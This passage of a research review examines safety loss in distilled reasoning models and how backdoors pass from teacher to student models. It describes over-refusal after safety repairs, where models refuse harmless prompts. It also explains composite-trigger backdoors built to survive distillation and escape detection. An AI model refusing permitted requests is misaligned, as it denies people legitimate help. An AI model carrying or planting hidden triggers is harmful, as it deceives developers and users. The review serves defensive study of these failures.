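| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect, because they compare groups of 25 answers with groups of five. If a model complied at random 10% of the time regardless of its reasoning, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.19 over five. Individual prompts give clearer evidence. On a request for help with identity theft, the Llama student's five chains led to scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers that followed each chain got the same score.

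To find where in the reasoning the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for the Llama student and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model complete the response ten times from each cut. In the Llama student, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain.

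Small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning had large effects. The Llama student refused in all 15 trials when its reasoning on identity theft began by noting that someone was asking for help, but its average score was 0.98 when the reasoning began by treating the question as the model's own problem. The other published examples show a similar pattern. The average score was never above 0.11 after openings that describe a user or someone else making the request, while results after other openings ranged from refusal to nearly full compliance.

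The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the two openings on identity theft led to scores of 0.13 and 1.00. The two students have different starting checkpoints but the same teacher, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both got the pattern from R1, though they haven't tested the sentences on R1 itself. The pattern may also come from the subject matter of the students' training examples. Most are mathematics and code, where it makes sense to start working on the problem at once. A student that responds to a harmful request in the same way starts working on it without first reasoning about whether to help.

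The experiment can't fully explain why refusal was lost. It covers only prompts where the outcome was uncertain. The Llama student and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size and in nearly everything about their training, so the contrast between them may not come from distillation.

### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked at the numbers inside the model instead of its text. At each token a language model computes a vector called a hidden state, $h$. They trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to estimate from this vector whether the model was going to refuse:

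$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\sigma(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $W$ and $b$ are learned during training. The probe was trained on 256 examples and classified more than 95% of new ones correctly. Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token of the reasoning that models wrote about harmful requests.

In models that did badly on safety tests, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the reasoning before the answer. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often, as the format explanation predicts.

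They traced the fall to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they calculated how its output alone would change the probe's estimate at the point of the fall. Most heads had little effect, but some pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the unsafe-response rate below 10%.

The probe may have learned to detect harmful topics rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal were responses to harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers came from harmless conversations. A high value during the reasoning would then mean that the student had detected harm, not that it was on course to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that refusal is harder to capture with a single direction in the hidden states of reasoning models than in those of ordinary chat models. When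 they removed that direction, compliance with harmful requests rose, but scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. The experiment with the attention heads is stronger evidence than the probe's readings because it changed what the models wrote.

The two papers seem to place the failure at opposite ends of the reasoning, although both studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their findings are compatible if the first sentence steers the rest of the reasoning and the attention heads draw on that reasoning just before the answer begins, but neither paper tests this.

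Neither paper shows how a safety-trained model loses its refusals, because neither examined the 70B student. In the R1 students they studied, any refusal signal came from pretraining or from the distillation data. Both papers suggest that some students need less new training than would be expected from their unsafe-response rates.

### Repairing the whole R1 family

Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom repaired all six R1 students and R1 itself in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They fine-tuned the models on about 50,000 examples. Some covered risks such as discrimination and infringement of rights, and the rest were general reasoning examples, which the team added to protect the models' skills.

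They tested the models in Chinese before and after the repair. In one part of the test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about risky content. In the other it responds to risky questions, and the test measures how often it declines, how often it responds responsibly with constructive guidance, and how often the response is harmful. These are averages over the six students:

| Models | Correct risk identification (higher is better) | Refusal (higher is better) | Responsible response (higher is better) | Harmful response (lower is better) |
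|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models used for comparison | 76.17% | 60.65% | 55.58% | 5.58% |
| R1 students | 74.00% | 59.36% | 50.65% | 3.13% |
| Repaired students | 83.12% | 66.92% | 65.88% | 1.55% |

The repaired students did better than both other groups on every measure. The effect of distillation is less clear. The rate of harmful responses fell from 5.58% to 3.13%, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe.

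Their comparison models are also all chat models, so only the 70B student is compared with the checkpoint it started from. Its risk identification fell from 87.43% to 82.58%, nearly four standard errors on the 1,567 questions that the published percentages imply. Its harmful responses also fell, from 6.91% to 3.46%, or from 32 to 16 of the implied 463 questions. Refusals rose slightly, which could easily be chance. On this Chinese test, the 70B student became worse at recognising risky content but no more likely to produce it, whereas Zhou and colleagues found clear losses with English prompts.

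The repaired models kept most of their reasoning ability. Scores on a mathematics test changed by between −3.1 and +1.1 points, and scores on a programming test fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The paper overstates the rise in refusals across the seven repaired models. The text gives the figure as 18.39 points, but the table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, which is 8.39 points.

The safety examples covered some of the same kinds of risk as the test, so the gains on other risks may be smaller. Zhang, Lei and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, so part of the rise in refusals may have come from greater caution in general.

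### Refusals copied from o1-mini

Writing tens of thousands of safety examples is expensive. It seems easier to send harmful requests to a model that refuses well and train the student on its responses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They sent it about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three small chat models on its responses, updating only about 0.5% of each student's parameters.

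On a separate test of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini's unsafe-response rate was 3.1%. All three students ended with higher rates than they started with.

| Student | Before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's rise could have been due to chance, although it gave fewer safe responses and more nonsensical ones. The students also scored about 5 to 8 points lower on school mathematics.

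The students saw thousands of refusals, so a lack of refusals in their training data can't explain this failure. Neither can training only some of the weights, since Gemma's rate still rose to 19.8% when the researchers trained all its parameters. Size may play some part, since Qwen3-14B's rate rose by 0.9 points and the 8B version's by 2.6. But a larger student doesn't reliably prevent the rise, which was 6.8 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 8.4 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

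Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the weakened refusal to "boundary" responses, which are safe but engage with the dangerous subject, for example by discussing a controversial historical event or managing a risky role-play. A judge model classed 33.1% of o1-mini's responses as boundary responses and 57.2% as simple refusals. A student trained on careful partial answers may learn to discuss the subject without learning to judge where to stop.

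After training on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen were safer than they had been at the start. Gemma still became less safe, but the decline was smaller. But removing the other responses also cut the training data by more than 40%, so some of the benefit may have come from shorter training. Training a student on a random sample of the same size would separate the two effects.

A rise in unsafe responses can also reflect better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's responses in Swahili were invalid, meaning they made no sense or didn't address the prompt. After training, the share of invalid responses was about ten points lower, and the share of unsafe ones was higher by a similar amount. Some prompts had previously failed to draw an unsafe response only because the model couldn't write a coherent reply.

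### Teaching the policy along with the refusal

The students in that experiment saw o1-mini's final responses but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes reasoning central to safety training. As Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to recall a written safety policy in its reasoning and apply it to the request. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account. GPT-OSS-20B went through this kind of training, which may be one reason its refusals develop over the whole chain of reasoning.

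In STAR-1, Wang and colleagues adapted the supervised part of this method to the R1 students. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and sorted them into eight categories, each with its own written policy. They gave R1 a request with its category's policy, and R1 wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The training examples leave the policy out of the prompt, so the student has to learn to recall the relevant rules itself. GPT-4o then scored every example for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues kept a varied set of 1,000.

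This is again sequence distillation with the same teacher DeepSeek used, but the prompts are now harmful requests and the reasoning is about safety. The table shows the average share of safe responses across four tests and the average score across five reasoning tests.

| Size | Safe responses, chat model | Safe responses, R1 student | Safe responses, student after STAR-1 | Reasoning score before and after STAR-1 |
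|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2, then 43.0 |
| 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4, then 57.4 |
| 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3, then 55.2 |

A thousand examples were enough to make these students safer than chat models of the same size. Training the 8B student took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. From their own comparisons, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the success to the reasoning about policy and the strict filtering. The contrast with the o1-mini experiment fits this, but it isn't a controlled test, because the two studies used different teachers, students, languages and filters.

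### How little training a repair can take

If a student's first sentence can determine whether it refuses, a repair could target that sentence alone. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) took roughly this approach with two R1 students in *SAFEPATH*. They trained the students to begin their reasoning on harmful requests with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first", and left the rest of the reasoning untrained. The 8B student also trained on mathematics problems without the phrase.

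They compared the method with training on direct refusals and with SafeChain, a set of 40,000 examples of safe reasoning and answers. Harmfulness is the score on the StrongReject prompts (lower is better), and MATH500 is a set of math problems.

| Repair | Harmfulness, 7B | Harmfulness, 8B | MATH500, 7B | MATH500, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 | 90.4 |
| Direct refusal | 26.0 | 20.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
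| SafeChain | 32.5 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 86.2 |
| SafePath | 10.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 84.0 |

SafePath reduced harmfulness by far the most, and training the 8B student with it took a minute and a half, compared with more than seven hours for each of the other methods. The 8B student lost 6.4 points on MATH500, more than with either alternative, but it kept more of its ability on harder competition problems.

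Jeung and colleagues also report that inserting the phrase at the start of the reasoning made the students safer, even without any training. The phrase can therefore help diagnose why refusal weakened. If a student refuses a request only when the phrase is inserted, it can still connect the request with a refusal, and the problem is how its reasoning normally begins.

Yin and colleagues reduced the training data in another way. For each of 40,000 safety examples, they measured how far the probe's estimate of refusal fell at the end of the reasoning, then trained on the 700 with the largest falls. The rate of unsafe responses to plain harmful requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8B student and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7B student. Training on all 40,000 lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0% but reduced general knowledge slightly more. Their results table doesn't include training on 700 randomly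 chosen examples, which might have worked nearly as well, since 1,000 good examples were enough for STAR-1.

### The cost in harmless requests

R1 students usually aren't overcautious before a safety repair. In *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests, the 7B student scored 89.9 overall for answering harmless requests, compared with 83.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. A safety repair can lower the student's score enough to erase this lead, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the method.

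*STAR-S* (2026) reports how often R1-Distill-Qwen-14B refused harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Across two sets of these prompts, the average refusal rate was 12.9% before any repair, 15.0% after STAR-1 and 21.7% in the version from RealSafe-R1, another safety-tuning project. The percentages imply 550 prompts in total. With that many prompts, the rise after STAR-1 is less than one standard error, and the rise for RealSafe-R1 is nearly four. The paper's own method, which also trains the model to reason about safety rules, had the lowest rate, 11.6%.

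Refusals of harmless prompts can rise much more than this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of harmful political requests. The model then refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Its average unsafe-response rate on other kinds of harm fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, so that measure alone would have made the training look completely successful.

On-policy distillation may limit this damage. *SafeSteer* (2026) modified its teacher to refuse nearly everything, including harmless instructions. The students became safer but still answered 805 harmless AlpacaEval instructions as their starting checkpoints had. Those instructions are mostly ordinary tasks, so they are an easier test than XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions.

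The wording of the refusals used in training matters too. A refusal usually contains a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why the request is harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples that contained the statement, the explanation or both. The model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained with both parts, 48% with the statement alone and 71% with the explanation alone. The explanation-only version complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, the same share as the version trained with both parts. But it complied with 6% of a second set of malicious requests, compared with 2% for the other two versions.

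## Distilling from a backdoored teacher on clean prompts

An inherited backdoor is harder to find than lost refusals. A tester can find lost refusals by sending harmful requests, but only the attacker knows the backdoor's trigger. Suppose an attacker publishes a capable model with a backdoor, and a developer downloads it to use as a teacher. The developer chooses the distillation prompts, perhaps from a well-known public collection, and none of them contains the full trigger. Whether the backdoor reaches the student depends largely on which words make up the trigger and on whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its logits.

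### Six backdoors that did not reach the student

De Muri and colleagues began with six existing backdoors in versions of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Each trigger makes the model answer harmful requests. They distilled each teacher's logits into a clean Llama 2 chat model, using prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. They then tested the models on 300 harmful requests, each with and without the trigger. A judge model scored the responses, and the percentages below are averages over three runs.

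| Trigger | Teacher FTR | Teacher ASR | Student FTR | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Any one of several strings | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Several strings together | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| A phrase that gives the year | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| A mention of a particular company | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| One rare word, implanted through human-feedback training | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

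No student answered more than 5.7% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, and in three of the six students the trigger didn't raise the rate at all. The largest rise was 3 points, for the company trigger, from about 6 harmful answers to about 15. That difference is two standard errors, and one that large among six comparisons could easily be chance.

Five of these results are weak evidence about distillation, because the teachers' own triggers worked on only 10.3% to 36.7% of harmful requests. The last row is much better evidence. That teacher answered 93.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, but its student answered only 2.0%. The teacher also answered 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, so a careful developer might have rejected it. The student didn't inherit this fault either. It answered 1.3% of untriggered requests, close to the original chat model's rate of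 about 1%.

### Earlier attacks designed to survive distillation

Unlike those six backdoors, the image-classifier backdoors in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) were designed with distillation in mind. Ge, Wang and colleagues used a stand-in student to imitate the developer's distillation and adjusted the trigger, a pattern added to the image, until it worked on the student too. Averaged over students of several designs, the attack succeeded on 95.92% of handwritten digits, 94.79% of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and 90.19% of traffic signs.

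*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to text classifiers, such as models that decide whether a review is positive. Attack success rates in the student models ranged from about 60% to 99.8%. With ordinary triggers, the rate dropped from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the student.

These high rates don't prove that a backdoor passed from teacher to student. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, rebuilt the image attack and tested its trigger on models that had never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made those clean models choose the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Students of the backdoored teacher chose it 92% to 96% of the time, so the trigger alone can explain their results, and the backdoor had no measurable additional effect.

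The text attack has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues report that their triggers still worked when the teacher was clean. They chose trigger words that occurred only in examples with the target label, so a student could have learned to associate those words with the label from the clean dataset.

Wang and Zhao also built a backdoor that does pass this test. Its trigger made clean CIFAR-10 models choose the target label less than 5% of the time. After logit distillation on clean images, the trigger worked on 93% to 99% of images in three kinds of student, and the students kept nearly all their ordinary accuracy. Real backdoors can therefore survive clean distillation, at least in image classifiers.

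In *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025), Chen and colleagues claim that an image backdoor can stay inactive in the teacher and become active only in the student, so a developer who tested the teacher for backdoors would find nothing. Wang and Zhao dispute this because, in a simplified version of the attack, the trigger fooled most students only when it was strong enough to fool clean models as well. They didn't run the full attack, so the dispute remains open.

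### How common words can carry a trigger

The first six triggers that De Muri and colleagues tested rarely or never appear in Alpaca's instructions. A teacher whose backdoor depends on a rare string can assign almost the same probabilities as a clean model wherever the string is absent. In that case, a student trained to match those probabilities learns nothing about the trigger.

Their own attack, T-MTB, uses a composite trigger made of several words that are common individually but rarely occur together. Each of the three words in their trigger for Alpaca occurs about 4,000 to 5,000 times in the dataset, and all three occur together in 128 prompts. According to them, a teacher that has learned to respond to the combination also responds very slightly to each word alone. The shift is too small to change what the teacher usually writes, but it recurs in thousands of training examples.

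To illustrate such a shift, suppose a clean model has a 0.1% probability of starting its answer to an ordinary question with "Sorry". A backdoored teacher refuses when a prompt contains three particular words, and any one of them alone raises that probability to 2%. Suppose also that 50 of the distillation prompts contain exactly one of the words.

In logit distillation, the loss pushes the student's probability from 0.1% towards 2% on all 50 prompts. In sequence distillation, the student gets one sampled answer to each prompt. On average one of the 50 answers begins with "Sorry", and the chance that none does is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes unlikely words rarer still. At 0.7, the temperature that De Muri and colleagues used to generate their text, the 2% shrinks to

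$$\frac{0.02^{1/0.7}}{0.02^{1/0.7}+0.98^{1/0.7}}\approx 0.4\%$$

if a single other word has the remaining probability. Most datasets of this size would then contain no example of the shift at all.

Sampling at temperature 1 makes the signal noisy but doesn't remove it. On average, the student gets the same correction as it would from logits, because each rare answer that begins with "Sorry" pushes it strongly towards that word, which offsets the many weak pushes away from it. With 4,000 such prompts instead of 50, about 80 answers would begin with "Sorry". The student could learn from these, but the developer could also notice and delete them.

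A student that has learned a small effect for each word may respond strongly to all three together. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 2% adds about 3.0 to its log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the effects of the three words simply add up, the log-odds with the full trigger are

$$\ln\frac{0.001}{0.999}+3\times 3.015\approx 2.14$$

which corresponds to a probability of 89%. Two of the words would give only 29%. Effects in a real model need not add up this neatly, but the arithmetic shows how a student could respond to a combination that it never met in training.

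De Muri and colleagues tested their explanation by removing every Alpaca prompt that contained any of the trigger words and then putting the prompts back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as the share of these prompts grew. In another version, they restored the prompts with all three words first, then those with two, and finally those with one. Most of the rise came with the last group, which is also by far the largest. Triggers made of more frequent words also generally transferred better. When the trigger was a single word, however, little of the backdoor reached the student, which fits the explanation less well because a common word should provide plenty of signal.

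Alpaca isn't completely free of the trigger, since 128 of its prompts contain all three words. This hardly matters for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because the prompts are harmless and a normal teacher would have answered them anyway. It matters more for a second backdoor in the same paper, which makes the model reply in French. The teacher probably answered many of the 128 prompts in French, which would have put open examples of the behaviour in the training text. However, the harmful-answer backdoor still transferred on ShareGPT, a set of user conversations, and on a set of programming tasks, though neither dataset contained the full trigger designed for it.

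### Selective backdoors and general loss of refusal

De Muri and colleagues distilled teachers with composite backdoors into four kinds of student. All the results below use Alpaca prompts and a trigger designed for Alpaca. With the trigger, the teachers answered at least 96% of harmful requests or wrote in French at least 82% of the time. Without the trigger, they did either one less than 5% of the time.

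| Teacher and student | Harmful answers: FTR | Harmful answers: ASR | French: FTR | French: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9 | 23.9 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3 | 63.3 | 1.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 68.6 |

The Qwen student had the highest attack success rate on harmful requests, 63.3%, but most of that reflects weak refusal in general, since it answered 45.3% of them without any trigger. The trigger added 18 points in the Qwen student and 20 in the Llama 2 student. Because the Llama 2 student answered only 5.1% of harmful requests without the trigger, it is a much clearer case of a hidden, selective backdoor. The Llama 3 student shows nearly the same pattern as Llama 2.

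The trigger's 18-point effect on the Qwen student still matters. Without the trigger, the student gave safe responses to 54.7% of the requests, and the trigger removed at least a third of those responses. In the Llama 2 student, it removed about a fifth. The Qwen student therefore has both weak ordinary refusals and a backdoor, and a developer who repaired the refusals might leave the backdoor in place.

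The Mistral student shows no harmful-answer backdoor. It answered 21.1% of requests without the trigger and 20.7% with it. The paper doesn't give the rate before distillation for either Mistral or Qwen, so it is unclear whether distillation caused either student's harmful answers. De Muri and colleagues count both students as evidence that their method generalises to other model families. For harmful answers, only the Qwen student's 18-point gap supports that claim.

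The French backdoor is easier to interpret because a student that merely loses its refusals won't start writing French. Students of a clean teacher did so about 0% of the time. All four students in the table replied in French to between half and two thirds of triggered prompts, or slightly more, and rarely did so otherwise. This includes the Mistral student, so a change of model family doesn't in itself stop a backdoor. (Two of the French results are identical to the decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

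The closest comparison with the rare triggers is also in the Llama 2 row, where the student model and prompts were the same. The backdoor in the teacher from human-feedback training fired on 93.3% of triggered requests, and its student's fired on 2.0%. For the composite teacher and its student, the rates were 96.3% and 25.3%. The teachers' rates were similar, so the gap between the students isn't simply due to a much stronger composite teacher. But the teachers went through different training, so the trigger may not account for all of it.

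### What a clean teacher's students do

The Llama 3 students that De Muri and colleagues distilled from a clean teacher also gave some harmful answers. The teacher itself answered 10% of the harmful requests. The table compares the clean teacher's students, tested without a trigger, with students of a teacher whose trigger was designed for Alpaca.

| Distillation prompts | Clean teacher, no trigger | Backdoored teacher, no trigger | Backdoored teacher, with trigger |
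|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 10.0 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| ShareGPT | 9.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| Programming tasks | 9.0 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Mathematics | 20.0 | 15.8 | 24.0 |

On an ordinary safety test, the backdoored teacher produced the safer students, probably because De Muri and colleagues had also trained it to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A developer choosing between the two teachers by their students' refusal rates would pick the backdoored one. General benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either. The backdoored teacher scored 0.66 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original model scored 0.68. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, the gap was larger, at 0.46 to 0.55.

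The smaller transfers are also modest compared with the control. After distillation on ShareGPT, the trigger raised harmful answers from 2.2% to 7.8%. This rise is more than three standard errors on 300 prompts, so the student does seem to respond to the trigger, but 7.8% is still below the 9.0% that a clean teacher's student reached with no trigger. After distillation on mathematics, most of the 24.0% harmful-answer rate was present without the trigger, and a clean teacher's student came close to that rate.

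The paper gives no rate for a clean teacher's student on requests with the trigger words inserted. These words are scattered at random through a request and make it ungrammatical, so inserting other common words might also have weakened the students' refusals. The earlier test, where inserting rare strings had no clear effect, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for students of the composite teachers.

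An attacker can plan for several datasets at once by including trigger words from each. When De Muri and colleagues planned for Alpaca, ShareGPT and the programming tasks together, the student distilled on ShareGPT answered 59.9% of triggered requests and 6.4% of untriggered ones, the largest selective transfer of harmful answers in their main experiments. But their test inserts the words for all the anticipated datasets into each request, so the student may have answered more often because it saw more trigger words, not because it had learned each word's effect better.

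Guessing the distillation dataset wrongly weakened the attack but often didn't stop it. The French trigger designed for Alpaca still worked on half the prompts after distillation on programming tasks, but on only 10.6% after distillation on mathematics. In the summary of their ICLR 2026 paper, De Muri and colleagues say that the backdoor can "often" transfer under partial information, and they also study the cases where it fails.

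Much also depends on how the developer trains the student. De Muri and colleagues describe the attack as robust to these choices, but the results for the harmful-answer backdoor vary widely:

| Student training | FTR | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, usual learning rate | 2.0 | 23.9 | 0.60 |
| All weights, learning rate five times higher | 18.0 | 78.9 | 0.38 |
| LoRA, highest learning rate tested | 3.7 | 48.2 | 0.58 |
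| LoRA, largest batches tested | 5.2 | 11.0 | 0.60 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The 78.9% in the second row came with severe damage to the student, which a developer would notice. The third row is more troubling because the student inherited twice as much of the backdoor as usual while its MMLU score hardly changed. A developer can't assume the 24% in the first row is typical.

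### Sampled text and logits

De Muri and colleagues trained all these students on logits, so their results don't show what happens when a student learns only from the teacher's text. Mansurov and colleagues compared training on logits with training on text, using the same 3,000 general-knowledge questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They tried four triggers to make the teachers refuse ordinary requests. One combined three common words, and the other three were rare: an invented word and two five-digit numbers. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused, with the results for the three rare triggers averaged.

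| Student | Composite trigger, text | Composite trigger, logits | Rare triggers, text | Rare triggers, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 | 69.0 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 85.5 | 2.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0 | 56.5 | 1.2 | 22.2 |

The same students refused at most 6% of requests without the trigger, so the high rates in the logit columns depend on the trigger. Logits gave the higher rate for all 16 combinations of student and trigger, and the difference between a rate of 3% and one of 69% is far too large to be noise, even in a single run. The larger student in each family, which started from the same model as the teacher, inherited more of the backdoor than the smaller one.

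The rare-trigger columns conflict with the earlier result. Mansurov and colleagues say that standard backdoors failed for De Muri and colleagues under sequence distillation, but that test also used logits. Rare triggers therefore hardly transferred through logits in De Muri and colleagues' experiment but transferred quite often in Mansurov and colleagues'. The difference may depend partly on the behaviour being transferred, since a safety-trained student can already refuse requests, while answering harmful ones goes against its training. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers also responded more consistently, refusing at least 98.5% of triggered requests, whereas most of the earlier teachers responded weakly to their triggers.

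Their measurements also suggest that the new teachers' backdoors were less well confined to prompts with the trigger. On prompts without it, the typical probability of each successive token in the teachers' fixed refusal sentence was about 76% in the Qwen teacher and 61% in the Gemma teacher. In the same-size starting checkpoints it was about 1% and 4%, measured with the trigger present. Most of the teachers' high average probably comes from the later tokens, which follow almost automatically once the sentence has begun. Even so, the backdoor training had changed the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts, and logit distillation can pass on some of that change without any trigger word in the data.

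This would also explain why the students never used the teacher's wording when they refused. The teacher answers ordinary questions normally, and the loss compares the two models only along those answers. The student can learn that an answer has become more likely to begin with a refusal, but it never trains on the rest of the teacher's refusal.

Mansurov and colleagues examined 60 refusals that Qwen3-1.7B students gave after logit distillation with rare triggers. In 14 of them, the stated reason was a problem with the trigger, such as its being an invalid term or a mistyped year. Such a refusal looks like a sensible check on the input, so a developer could easily miss the backdoor behind it. It may also mean that the student learned to refuse prompts containing any odd string. The starting checkpoints rarely refused the same prompts, so distillation did change the students' behavior. But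 the researchers report no tests with other rare words and numbers, which would be needed to show that the change is specific to the trigger.

They also distilled students on sequences of numbers with at most three digits, so no five-digit trigger can occur in the data, though its digits can. After logit distillation, Gemma-4B refused 35.0% and 16.0% of requests with the two numeric triggers, 10.5% with the invented word and 2.0% with the composite trigger. The explanation from common parts predicts this ranking, since digits are the only trigger parts in the data. The Qwen students don't show the pattern clearly.

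### Does benchmark knowledge pass where a backdoor does not?

Mansurov and colleagues contrast the backdoor with benchmark knowledge, which they found did pass to students through sampled text. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, they trained students on Dolly answers as well as number sequences, neither of which included benchmark questions. All four students trained on Dolly answers sampled from a benchmark-trained teacher scored higher on GPQA Diamond, by 4.8 points on average.

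GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, each with four options. The students began with scores between 24% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The largest gain, Gemma-4B's rise from 29.3% to 35.9%, is 13 more correct answers, or about 1.4 standard errors. All four students improved, which is somewhat more convincing, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

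A control with a clean teacher exists only for Qwen3-0.6B. The student's GPQA score didn't change after training on Dolly text from the clean teacher, but it rose by 5 points, or ten questions, with text from the benchmark-trained teacher. The ARC-Challenge benchmark of school science questions is a stronger test because it is much larger. The student scored 57.3% on it after training on text from the benchmark-trained teacher and 49.2% after training on text from the clean one, a difference of nearly four standard errors. The benchmark-trained teacher had trained on ARC questions that weren't in the test, so the student gained some skill at such questions, or at their multiple-choice format, rather than leaked answers.

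In the Gemma family, ARC scores barely changed. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that these students had little room to improve. That is reasonable for Gemma-4B, which began at 89.4%, slightly above its teacher. It doesn't explain Gemma-2B, which began at 77.8%, almost 11 points below its teacher, and gained at most 0.3 points.

They explain the contrast by saying that benchmark training, like other broad traits, changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a backdoor changes them only where the trigger is present. This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in sensitivity. On the benchmarks, a student's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. When a student is close to guessing, the options are nearly tied and a tiny shift can change the answer. On the backdoor test, the student has to write a whole response, and a refusal appears only if it is the most likely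 way to begin, so the test would miss a rise in its probability from 0.1% to 2%.

Training on text does raise a more sensitive measure of the backdoor, the typical probability of each token in the teacher's refusal sentence on triggered prompts. For Gemma-4B, this probability rose from about 4% in the original model to 25% after training on sampled Dolly answers and 56% after logit distillation. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 1% to 11% with text and 35% with logits. Some of the rise may come from learning the general style of the teacher's answers, which a student of a clean teacher would learn too. Mansurov and colleagues ran no clean-teacher control for the backdoor, so it isn't yet clear whether sampled text transfers none of the backdoor or just too little to change what the student writes.

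## When the distillation prompts contain the trigger

So far the attacker has controlled only the teacher. But developers often gather prompts from public sources, and an attacker who can add to those sources can also put the trigger into the distillation prompts. The teacher then shows the planted behaviour in its answers, and the student trains on those answers. The student may well end up with a backdoor, but it may differ from the teacher's. For example, the student may respond to strings that the teacher ignored, or only when the trigger is in a certain place. It may also have learned the behaviour from the triggered examples alone.

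Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied these possibilities with a simple backdoor. A fixed, rare two-letter string makes the model respond to an ordinary request with a fixed one-sentence refusal. They implanted this backdoor in teachers from three model families and distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family: Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters to 0.5 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion to 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion to 1 billion). The students trained on 3,000 instructions from Dolly, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger. The loss weighted the teacher's text and its logits equally.

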